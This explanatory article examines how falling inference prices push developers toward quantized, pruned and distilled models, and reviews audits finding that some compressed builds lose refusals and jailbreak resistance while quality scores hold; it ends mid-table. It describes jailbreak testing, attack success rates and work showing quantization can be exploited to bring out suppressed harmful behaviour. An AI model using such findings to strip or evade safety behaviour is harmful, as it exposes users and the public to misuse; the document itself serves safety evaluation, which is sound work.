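# Inference cost pressure and the safety of distilled and quantized AI models

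## How demand for cheap AI output leads to compressed models

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. Running the model, called inference, costs money for every token because each one takes time on expensive chips. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. To make inference cheaper, developers, companies that host models, and people who run models on their own machines store the weights with fewer digits, remove some of them, train a small model to imitate a large one, or let the model write less before it answers.

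Buyers can easily compare models by price and by score on a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions. It is harder to see from outside whether a model refuses to help with a poisoning, signals doubt when it is likely to be wrong, or resists prompts worded to get around its rules. If buyers choose by price and score, these other properties could survive intact, since a good copy of a model reproduces its behavior as well as its knowledge, or they could decay without anyone noticing.

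### How fast prices fall

The price of a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index 2025, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The pressure continued in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS.

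Estimates of how fast prices fall each year differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, picked a benchmark score, found the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitted an exponential trend to the prices per token. Depending on the benchmark and the score, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price data run from November 2021 to February 2025. For instance, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 cost $0.12 per million tokens and beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Epoch left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. These models use so many more tokens that buyers can no longer tell much about their bill from the price per token.

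In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price at the time. They focused on the cost-performance frontier, the models for which no rival is both cheaper and better on the chosen score. There the price of a given result fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, far less than Epoch's median. For software engineering they had 13 data points and could not rule out that the price had stayed flat. Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can occur together because if tokens become ten times cheaper but the next small gain in performance takes a hundred times as many computations, the record run costs ten times more than before. Buyers who want the best performance therefore face rising bills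 and have more reason to cut them, even as last year's quality gets cheaper.

Epoch has since estimated cost per task as well. *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives one of their examples: OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004. The estimate assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest adequate model, which real customers do not do.

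The slowest estimated price decline comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which builds a price index from hundreds of models on sale, whereas the other studies track the cheapest models. Adjusted for quality, the list price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, but it did not fall in the last seven months of that period. Zhu does not conclude whether the price per completed task rose or fell. His token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and every interval he computes includes both a rise and a fall. His per-task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier, too few to test their result.

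Zhu found that the list prices of models already on the market fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all the savings came from new models, which offered more capability at a similar price. Customers who keep the same model therefore save little, and those who want the advertised steep fall in prices have to switch models repeatedly. Each switch puts a different model behind the same product, with its own training and refusal behavior.

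Better chips explain only part of the fall in AI prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. After removing hardware gains and the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to algorithmic progress, which they define broadly to include better training data and distillation. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* names quantization and distillation among the causes. None of these sources estimates how much of the fall is due to compression.

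### Four ways to cut the cost

**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers normally train a model at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights takes 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB. A "4-bit" copy usually needs slightly more than four bits per weight because each small block of weights also needs a shared scale. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, for example, adds half a bit per weight. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model takes 70 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 39 GB, so it fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory instead of the two or more that the original needs.

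The compressed model also runs faster. To produce each token, the chip reads every weight from memory, and for a single user this takes longer than the arithmetic. If the memory delivers 3,000 GB a second, reading 140 GB takes 47 milliseconds, which limits output to about 21 tokens a second. Reading 39 GB takes 13 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 76. A host that serves many users together reads the weights once for the whole batch, so the gain per token is smaller, but the spare memory leaves room for more users.

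The price of the smaller file is rounding. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the operation as

Q(x) = s · round((x − z) / s) + z

where s is the distance between neighbouring values and z is an offset. Take a block of four weights: 0.11, −0.42, 0.30 and 0.73. Sixteen evenly spaced values from the lowest to the highest lie (0.73 + 0.42) ÷ 15 = 0.077 apart, and rounding gives:

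| Original weight | Step (0 to 15) | Stored value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 7 | 0.117 | +0.007 |
| −0.42 | 0 | −0.420 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 9 | 0.270 | −0.030 |
| 0.73 | 15 | 0.730 | 0 |

No error can exceed half a step, or 0.038. But the step size depends on the smallest and largest weights in the block. Adding a single weight of 3.00 triples the step to 0.228, and 0.11 then comes back as 0.036.

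How much an error matters depends on the input that the weight multiplies. The error of 0.030 is harmless if the third input is almost always zero, but it distorts the output if that input is usually large. Quantization methods such as AWQ and GPTQ therefore run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find out where precision matters most. AWQ protects the weights that multiply large inputs. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. GGUF is a file format popular with people who run models at home, and it has its own family of quantizers, including the common Q4_K_M. MXFP4 is a 4-bit number format whose values lie closer together near zero.

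Anyone who has the weights can quantize a finished model, including third parties who had no part in its training. This is usually called post-training quantization. In quantization-aware training, the developer instead simulates low precision during training so that the model adapts to it. One original model can end up in circulation as dozens of files, or builds, that differ in number of bits, method and calibration data.

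A well-compressed model loses little on the usual tests. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, kept 99.8% of its knowledge score and 87% of its reasoning score after 4-bit quantization with AWQ. A buyer who looked only at the knowledge score would think the compressed model was cheaper and almost as good.

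**Pruning** removes weights. The crudest method sets the smallest ones to zero. Pruning half of the block above this way deletes 0.11 and 0.30, and the error on the third weight is ten times what rounding caused. Better methods, such as Wanda and SparseGPT, also use sample text to select which weights to remove, but they still do more damage than quantization. When von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 76.8% to 19.5%. Zeros scattered at random save little time on ordinary chips, so some methods zero two weights in every group of four, a pattern that certain chips can exploit, and others remove whole neurons or layers.

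Low-rank approximation is a related method that replaces a large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones. Replacing a 4,096 by 4,096 table with a 4,096 by 512 table and a 512 by 4,096 table cuts the number of weights by three quarters, from 16.8 million to 4.2 million, but loses any pattern too complex for the smaller tables to represent.

**Distillation** trains a smaller model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. A student with 8 billion weights reads about a ninth as many bytes per token as a teacher with 70 billion, and its owner can quantize it afterwards to save more. In the simpler version the teacher writes answers to a large set of prompts and the student learns to reproduce the text. Training minimises

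−Σ log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

which means that for each token y_t that the teacher wrote, given the prompt x and the tokens before it, the student pays a penalty that grows as its own probability for that token shrinks. The teacher's text is all this takes, so anyone who can query the teacher can attempt it.

The other version uses more information. Before a model picks a token it assigns a probability to every candidate, and the student can learn to match the full set of probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

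KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) · log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

summed over all candidate tokens v. Where the teacher gives three candidates 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.027, and it reaches zero only when the two agree exactly. Distillation can also repair a pruned model. The two projects from which von Rad and colleagues took their distilled models first shrank the original and then trained the result with the original as its teacher.

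**Shorter reasoning** cuts the number of tokens a model generates without changing its weights. Reasoning models may generate orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary ones on the same benchmark, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), an analysis of 151 runs on seven benchmarks. The extra tokens were worth their cost mainly on step-by-step tasks, and much less so on recall tasks or on tests where models already score near the maximum. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 8,000 tokens of reasoning cost 8 cents, and a budget of 1,000 tokens reduces that to 1 cent. Few engineering changes save as much for so little effort, so developers offer the budget as a setting, and a customer with a large bill will probably try lowering it first.

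### Why refusal comes late in training, and why compression objectives have no term for it

Developers build a chat model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, is by far the most expensive, and in it the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. The pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a bomb recipe. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of instructions and good replies, and commonly adds reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model learns to refuse requests during these later stages. This order is practical because a model can hardly decline a request before it has learned to treat a prompt as a request, and because a developer who changes the rules about what to decline does not want to pay for pretraining again.

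Refusal therefore depends on a comparatively small adjustment to an existing model. Suppose safety training moved the third weight in the block above from 0.28 to 0.30. Both values round to 0.27 in the 4-bit copy, which erases the adjustment. A real model spreads each behaviour over many weights, and rounding errors partly cancel, so the example only shows that such a loss is possible.

Nothing in the arithmetic of compression guards against it. The standard target for a quantizer is the reconstruction error, which Wee and colleagues define for one layer as

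‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

where W stands for the weights and X for the inputs (some methods round the inputs too). It is the squared difference between the layer's output before and after rounding, measured on the calibration data. An error that tips a refusal into compliance counts for exactly as much as an error of the same size that swaps one synonym for another. And if the calibration data are encyclopaedia articles, as in the experiments of Wee and colleagues, harmful requests do not enter the sum at all. Distillation has the same gap. The student can pick up refusals where the training prompts include requests that the teacher refused, and a training set of mathematics problems contains none.

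This argument does not establish whether refusals break sooner than other behaviour when the reconstruction error is small but not zero. A copy with no error would refuse exactly when the original does, and a copy with a small error will behave the same way as the original most of the time, with or without the term.

Wee and colleagues quantized both weights and inputs to 4 bits, which is more aggressive than the weight-only quantization used in most downloaded models. They then tested the models on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. Fine-tuning had raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 50.3 to 62.6. With the best existing quantizer, the model kept 96% of its average accuracy on eleven general tasks, but its safety score fell to 57.5, a loss of about two fifths of the gain from fine-tuning. The score recovered to 60.1 when the team added a term to the quantization objective that keeps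 the quantized model close to the fine-tuned model and away from the pretrained one.

They also criticize perplexity, the usual check on a compressed model, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Fine-tuning had worsened the model's perplexity from 6.14 to 7.23, so anyone who judged by that number alone would have preferred the version without safety training. But across the existing quantizers they tested, worse perplexity mostly went with worse safety scores, which fits poorly with their claim that the two are decoupled. Picking the safe option in a multiple-choice test also differs from refusing a harmful request, which has to be tested by sending the request and reading the reply.

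### How researchers measure refusal, over-refusal, robustness and calibration

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To compare a model with its compressed copy, researchers send both the same list of harmful requests and label the replies. A short list gives an imprecise estimate. With 100 prompts, a refusal rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a copy that refuses 87% may be no worse than an original that refuses 90%.

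Researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, because a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. They usually test for it with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Both measures are needed to interpret a drop in refusals, which can mean either that a compressed copy has become more permissive in general or that it has lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A copy badly damaged by heavy compression may also answer a harmful request with gibberish. This doesn't help a criminal, but a study that counts only refusals will record it as a safety failure.

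Robustness means keeping the intended behaviour when prompts are adversarial or unusual. For adversarial prompts, the common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or manipulative prompts that yield a harmful reply. Many of these prompts are jailbreaks, which disguise a forbidden request with a story, a role or a code so that the model fails to decline it. A compressed model can refuse every plain request and still comply with disguised ones. Von Rad and colleagues score refusal of misuse, exaggerated caution and resistance to jailbreaks as separate parts of safety. They use "robustness" for a milder property, stability under typing errors and unfamiliar kinds of input.

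Calibration (unrelated to calibration data) is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence can be a number in the model's output or the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first group is 20 points overconfident and the second has no gap, so the error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points. The model's overall accuracy is 66%, but another model with the same accuracy could have confidence levels that are a much better or worse guide to which answers to trust.

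Researchers can measure calibration with just an answer key, but measuring refusal and attack success requires reading the replies, often thousands of them. For this, most studies use an LLM judge, a second language model that labels each reply as harmful, safe or refusing but sometimes makes mistakes. Von Rad and colleagues checked their two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller classifier, against human labels on 200 replies. GPT-4o agreed with the humans 97% of the time and the classifier 91%.

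The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because chance alone would have given about 69% agreement. This follows from the figure and its Cohen's kappa of 0.71, a measure that discounts the agreement two labellers would reach by chance (1 is perfect). The 9% error rate can also be larger than the difference in refusal rate between an original model and its compressed copy. If the judge errs in the same way on both, much of the error cancels in the comparison. But the errors may not cancel if compression has changed the style of the replies, for instance by making them rambling or repetitive, and part of the measured change in refusal rate may then come from the judge.

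## An audit of quantized models that kept their quality and lost refusals

People who quantize a model usually test the copy's quality, and if the score holds up they may postpone or skip the safety tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a good quality score justifies this. Earlier work on compression, such as *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024), had already given reason for doubt. But according to Kadadekar, an independent researcher, nobody had yet run the same quality and safety tests on copies in the three most common formats.

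Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* and *Technical Report 134 v3* (both 2026) describe the same experiment in more detail. Banterhearts is a research project that works on consumer hardware and names no individual authors. Neither report has been peer reviewed. Readers can check Kadadekar's numbers against the reports, but the reports are not a replication because they use the same data.

### The builds and the tests

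The six models have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion weights: Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-2, and Mistral-7B. Kadadekar tested them at seven GGUF levels, from 16 bits down to Q2_K, which stores roughly 2.5 bits per weight, and also made 4-bit GPTQ copies of all six and 4-bit AWQ copies of every model except Phi-2, where AWQ failed. The two 7B models had no 16-bit version in the GGUF software, so their 8-bit copies served as the reference. This gives 51 combinations of model and format, including six reference copies and 45 builds to compare with them.

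Each build answered 735 prompts that tested quality on tasks including summarization, question answering, coding and creative writing. Kadadekar scored the output in three ways. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how close the output's meaning is to that of a reference text, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words the two share, and a coherence score compares numerical representations of sentences.

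The safety battery had 468 prompts: 100 openly harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, 50 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 198 from BBQ, which tests for stereotypes. The replies were labelled by a program that looks for about 15 typical refusal phrases and by an LLM judge, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The published changes in the keyword refusal rate are all multiples of 1/220, so that rate seems to cover both the 100 openly harmful requests and the 120 jailbreaks. A drop in the rate can therefore mean that a quantized model refuses fewer openly harmful requests, resists fewer jailbreaks, or both.

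Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality stays within 2 percentage points of the original's while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. In practice, the quality condition only limits how far quality can fall, so a build whose quality score rises by 8 points still qualifies.

### Nine builds that a quality test would pass

Nine builds met the rule, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The table gives all changes in percentage points.

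| Model | Format | BERTScore | Refusal, by keywords | Refusal, by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
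| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

A tenth build, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality limit, and its refusal rate, as measured by keywords, fell by 11.4 points. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B also refused much less often, but their quality fell by 13 to 14 points, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

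The milder GGUF formats did much better. At Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit level, refusal as scored by the judge moved by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six builds, Phi-2, because its truthfulness score had changed by 11 points and the rule was to reject any change of more than 10 points in either direction. The rejection means little, since the score had gone up and, with only 50 questions, the standard error of a single truthfulness score is about 7 points.

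When Llama-3.2-3B was quantized to Q4_K_M, its BERTScore fell by 0.9 points and its keyword refusals fell by exactly 10. That satisfies the rule as Kadadekar words it, but this version is missing from the list. The judge found no change in its refusals.

### Keyword counts and judges disagree

Kadadekar describes Gemma, the judge model, as the source of the main safety labels, but the paper's list of refusal losses uses keyword counts. The two measures often differ widely. For the reference copy of Mistral-7B, the keyword program counts 24% refusals and the judge counts 91%, because Mistral tends to open its refusals with phrases the program misses, such as "I must clarify that I". For Llama-3.2-1B in Q2_K, the refusal rate fell 57 points by the keyword count and 2 points by the judge's, though the judge may have mistaken the badly damaged model's rambling for refusals.

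On the judge's labels, all three GGUF builds that Kadadekar flags, including the near miss, stay under the 10-point limit. The five AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama and Phi-2 still exceed it, losing 22 to 44 points. They are also the only builds in the table that lost more than 18.3 points, which Banterhearts gives as the smallest change in refusal that its tests can reliably detect. The evidence for hidden danger therefore comes mainly from five builds of three small models.

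The refusal losses of the two Mistral 7B builds remain uncertain because Banterhearts leaves the AWQ and GPTQ copies out of its row-by-row list of judged results. Kadadekar's summary gives 56.8 points as the largest judged change under AWQ. That is larger than the change in any listed build, so a 7B copy may have lost far more refusals than keyword matching detected.

Kadadekar also had a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.87, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten flagged builds changed category. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma's figures, in which three of the ten already miss the limit. The agreement is more convincing for AWQ and GPTQ as a group, where the average loss of refusals was 34.4 points by Claude's labels and 34.5 by Gemma's. However, no human checked the labels, and both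 judges could make the same mistake on replies that add a disclaimer and then comply.

### Why the correlations change sign

Kadadekar calculated the correlation between quality and safety within each model for 36 pairs of measures. For every pair, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Builds that lost quality therefore did not consistently lose refusals across models, so quality scores could not stand in for safety tests.

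Two of the models show how this happens. Each cell gives the change in BERTScore, then the change in keyword refusals.

| Format | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | −2.6, −4.1 | +1.9, −3.2 |
| Q2_K | −14.2, −50.0 | −9.6, −56.8 |
| AWQ | −13.7, −24.5 | +8.3, −61.8 |
| GPTQ | −13.0, −47.7 | +8.5, −68.2 |

Qwen's quality and refusals fell together across its builds, with a correlation of +0.94. Llama lost both under Q2_K, but under AWQ and GPTQ it lost even more refusals while its quality score rose, and its correlation is −0.28. Banterhearts suggests, but did not test, that the weights behind fluent writing and those behind refusal overlap more in some models than in others.

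Pooling all the builds hides the difference between models. Their opposite trends cancel out, leaving a correlation of only +0.13 between BERTScore and keyword refusals. Someone who saw that figure would conclude that quality does not predict refusals, although a quality test would have given a useful warning for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kadadekar calls this Simpson's paradox. In the textbook version, every group shows the same trend and the pooled data show the opposite one, whereas here the trends differ between groups.

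The count of 36 out of 36 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six would share a sign only 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce a split in about 97% of pairs. The 36 pairs also include near duplicates, because Kadadekar counts raw scores and changes from the original separately, and subtracting a constant from all of a model's scores does not change their correlation. Each correlation rests on a handful of builds, so Kadadekar treats the individual builds as the decisive evidence. For a host who wants to skip safety tests, one confirmed example is enough to show that a build can pass on quality after losing a third of its refusals.

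### A screen based on how refusals open

Models tend to refuse in stock phrases, and builds that lost many refusals also varied the wording of the ones they had left. Llama-3.2-1B usually began with "I can't assist with", but under GPTQ its most common opening became "I can't fulfill that". Kadadekar turned this into a screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index:

RTSI = Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

The sum runs over four features of a build's refusals: the share that begin with the most common opening, the share of openings that occur only once, the entropy of the openings (a measure of how evenly they are spread), and the average length of a refusal in tokens. For each feature, φᵢ is the size of the change from the original, rescaled so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. The weight wᵢ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with the loss of refusals.

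In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 34 points, the share of unique openings rose by 41 points, and refusals were 68 tokens longer on average. Its index is 0.43, and Kadadekar counts 0.40 or above as high risk. With a limit of 0.10 for low risk, 23 of the 45 builds pass, and the other 22, including all ten flagged ones, go on to full safety tests.

Nobody has validated the index on other data. Kadadekar chose its features, weights and limits using the same 45 builds that the index then sorted. A check that left out one build at a time and recalculated the weights gave the same result, but it kept the same features and limits and still used other builds of the same model to calculate the weights. Leaving out a whole model would have been a harder test. Kadadekar looked for outside data but found no public collection of full refusal texts from several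 compressed copies of one model.

The screen also saves less work than it seems to. To see how refusals begin, a tester has to send harmful requests to both the original model and its quantized copy and collect the replies, which is most of the work of a safety test. Counting the refusals then takes little extra effort.

### Could the software or faulty builds explain the losses?

Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds, including the reference copies, in the program Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers. Comparing an AWQ copy with its original therefore mixes the effect of rounding with any effect of the software. Programs can differ in how they format a prompt or when they stop a reply, and a model trained to refuse within one chat format may refuse less in another. Banterhearts acknowledges that the software may account for part of the gap.

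Something besides rounding seems to have changed the quality scores. Under AWQ and GPTQ, the ROUGE-L score of Llama-3.2-1B rose by 26 and 27 points. Rounding adds errors to a model, and errors are unlikely to bring its answers so much closer to the reference texts. The Banterhearts safety report attributes the gain to compliance, because the quantized model writes long, coherent answers to harmful requests where the original wrote short refusals. But the quality scores come from a separate set of prompts, so those answers cannot have raised them. A change in the length or format of replies would be a simpler explanation. ROUGE-L and judged refusals were also negatively correlated within models (−0.63), as expected if a single difference in setup affected both.

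Some of the builds may also be faulty. Kadadekar made all 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies with the default settings of two tools, and they are not the files most people download. The 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about as much quality as its Q2_K build, which uses far fewer bits. By contrast, the AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B that von Rad and colleagues tested kept almost all of its knowledge score.

Kadadekar also looked inside the models for the cause of the lost refusals, but the results were inconclusive. This comparison ran the 16-bit originals and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in the same software, and measured the "refusal direction", a consistent difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. The direction in each copy had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, where 1 means identical. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful prompts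 took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was equally true of builds that kept their refusals. *Technical Report 146*, which describes these probes, adds that AWQ made models less certain of their first token and GPTQ made them more certain, although both formats produced hidden-danger builds. The intact refusal direction is consistent with the software having caused the losses, but also with damage in a part of the model that the probes did not cover.

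The software cannot explain all of the drop in refusals. Both 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B ran in Transformers, yet by the judge's count the refusal rate fell 30 points with GPTQ and only 16 with AWQ. Kadadekar does not report running the 16-bit originals in Transformers on the same harmful requests, which would show how much of the drop the software caused.

These doubts weaken the case against AWQ and GPTQ more than the case against the shortcut. A host needs to catch lost refusals whether they come from rounding, a faulty build or a badly formatted prompt, and BERTScore caught none of them in the five clearest cases. However, BERTScore is a weak check, and buyers mostly compare models on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. Kadadekar ran two of these, MMLU and ARC, but did not use them in the hidden-danger rule, so the audit does not establish whether they would have given a warning.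 The audit also did not measure over-refusal, so the lost refusals are harder to interpret.

### What other audits add

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii, Shvetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, tested 24 settings at 4 and 2 bits on four benchmarks and also had people rate replies. They found that the effect of a quantization method depends on the model, which agrees with Kadadekar's results, where one model lost 68 points under GPTQ and another lost 12. The finding also counts against general rankings of formats, such as Banterhearts's advice never to use AWQ or GPTQ where safety is critical.

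Other researchers have studied conditions that Kadadekar held fixed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), which compares the effect of rounding with that of random changes of matched size, cites two such studies. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal vary both the number of bits and the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Kadadekar used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token. Chat services commonly use higher temperatures, at which a build that only just refuses a request at 0 may sometimes comply.

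Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization Breaks the Format* that, in models that run on users' own devices, compression undermines the part of safety that depends on the chat format. If they are right, rounding and formatting are not fully separate explanations for Kadadekar's results, because a compressed copy may react more strongly than the original to a small difference in format.

The best evidence on larger models concerns a different kind of quantization. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, and hosts compress this cache to save memory without changing the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. In one setting, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, so perplexity, a more standard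 check than BERTScore, also failed to reveal the loss. Refusals began to collapse at bit widths that differed by up to four bits between model families, and no setting was safe for all of them.

Methods such as *Q-resafe* (2025) try to repair the safety of quantized models. Kadadekar points out that their developers also have to test the result with harmful requests, because a quality score would not reveal a failed repair. Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that attackers can exploit quantization to bring out harmful behaviour that the full-precision model suppresses.

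Skipping the direct test saves very little money. Kadadekar needed about 35 hours of computing on a single chip to generate the safety replies for all 51 rows and another 15 hours to judge them, or roughly an hour per row. The rented chip for the 7B models cost $0.77 an hour. Xu and colleagues put the time for their audit at 35 minutes.

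## An experiment on whether 4-bit rounding differs from random noise

When a quantized copy refuses less often than its original, as the worst builds in Kadadekar's audit did, the cause is unclear. Safety training may be so delicate that any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would weaken it. The direction of the change would then depend on the model, and every 4-bit build of that model should shift the same way. Alternatively, the particular errors a quantizer makes may push refusals up or down, so that another build with the same number of bits behaves differently.

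To find out, a researcher can disturb the weights by the same amount in a pattern that has nothing to do with quantization, and check whether refusals change in the same way. Gong and colleagues did this for general performance in 2024 and found that rounding and artificial noise had similar effects in some model families and different ones in others. Ege Kaya of the University of British Columbia applied the idea to refusals in November 2026, in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

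### The design

Kaya used three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and ran everything on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory, which took about 108 hours. The main 4-bit build is the default of mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple chips. This build uses plain rounding without calibration data and takes up 4.5 bits per weight. Every comparison is paired, so the original and the copy answer the same prompts. Both always pick the most likely token and stop after 128 tokens.

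Kaya tested the model in two settings. In the first, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. This tests how easily refusal fails once a reply has begun to comply. It is not meant as a realistic attack, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. In the second, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and wrote the whole reply itself, as it would in ordinary use.

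An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled each pair of request and reply by whether the reply did what the prompt asked. For the supplied-opening setting, Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had written them. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data. This practice, called pre-registration, stops a researcher from choosing the test after seeing the result. Kaya kept the plan in a private repository, so readers have to ask for its history to check the dates.

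### How much an 8-bit copy changes

An 8-bit copy of each model served as the null comparison, since it was expected to differ little from the original. It assigned almost exactly the same probabilities to ordinary text, but its replies in the supplied-opening setting matched the original's word for word in only 8% of cases for Qwen2.5-3B, 35% for Llama and 7% for Qwen3-4B. The judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the requests, respectively.

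Kaya calls this turnover churn. The changes went both ways and nearly cancelled. For Qwen2.5-3B, the percentages imply that about 29 replies became harmful and 25 stopped being harmful, a net shift of 0.7 points. Two runs of the original model gave identical text, so the software did not cause the churn. The likely cause is that many of these replies start out close to the line between complying and refusing, so a tiny error that changes one early token can change the rest of the reply.

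At 4 bits, churn roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Ordinary randomness can produce comparable disagreement. When Kaya let the original models pick tokens at random, two runs of the same model disagreed on 15.1% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama. A single request that the original refuses and the copy answers is therefore no evidence against the copy.

Other measurements also find that individual answers are unstable. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), rearranging the prompts that an 8-bit model processed together changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of its choices. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights that picks one of several options. In a small check, changing only the software altered 0.83% of its top choices, and changing only the precision from 16 to 8 bits altered the same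 share. Eight-bit rounding still has some effect of its own. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), two 8-bit builds of a decision model changed more answers than restarting the software did.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Because of the churn, Kaya looks at the net change in the compliance rate. The table shows this change in percentage points for the 4-bit copies, based on the judge's labels.

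| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model opens the reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

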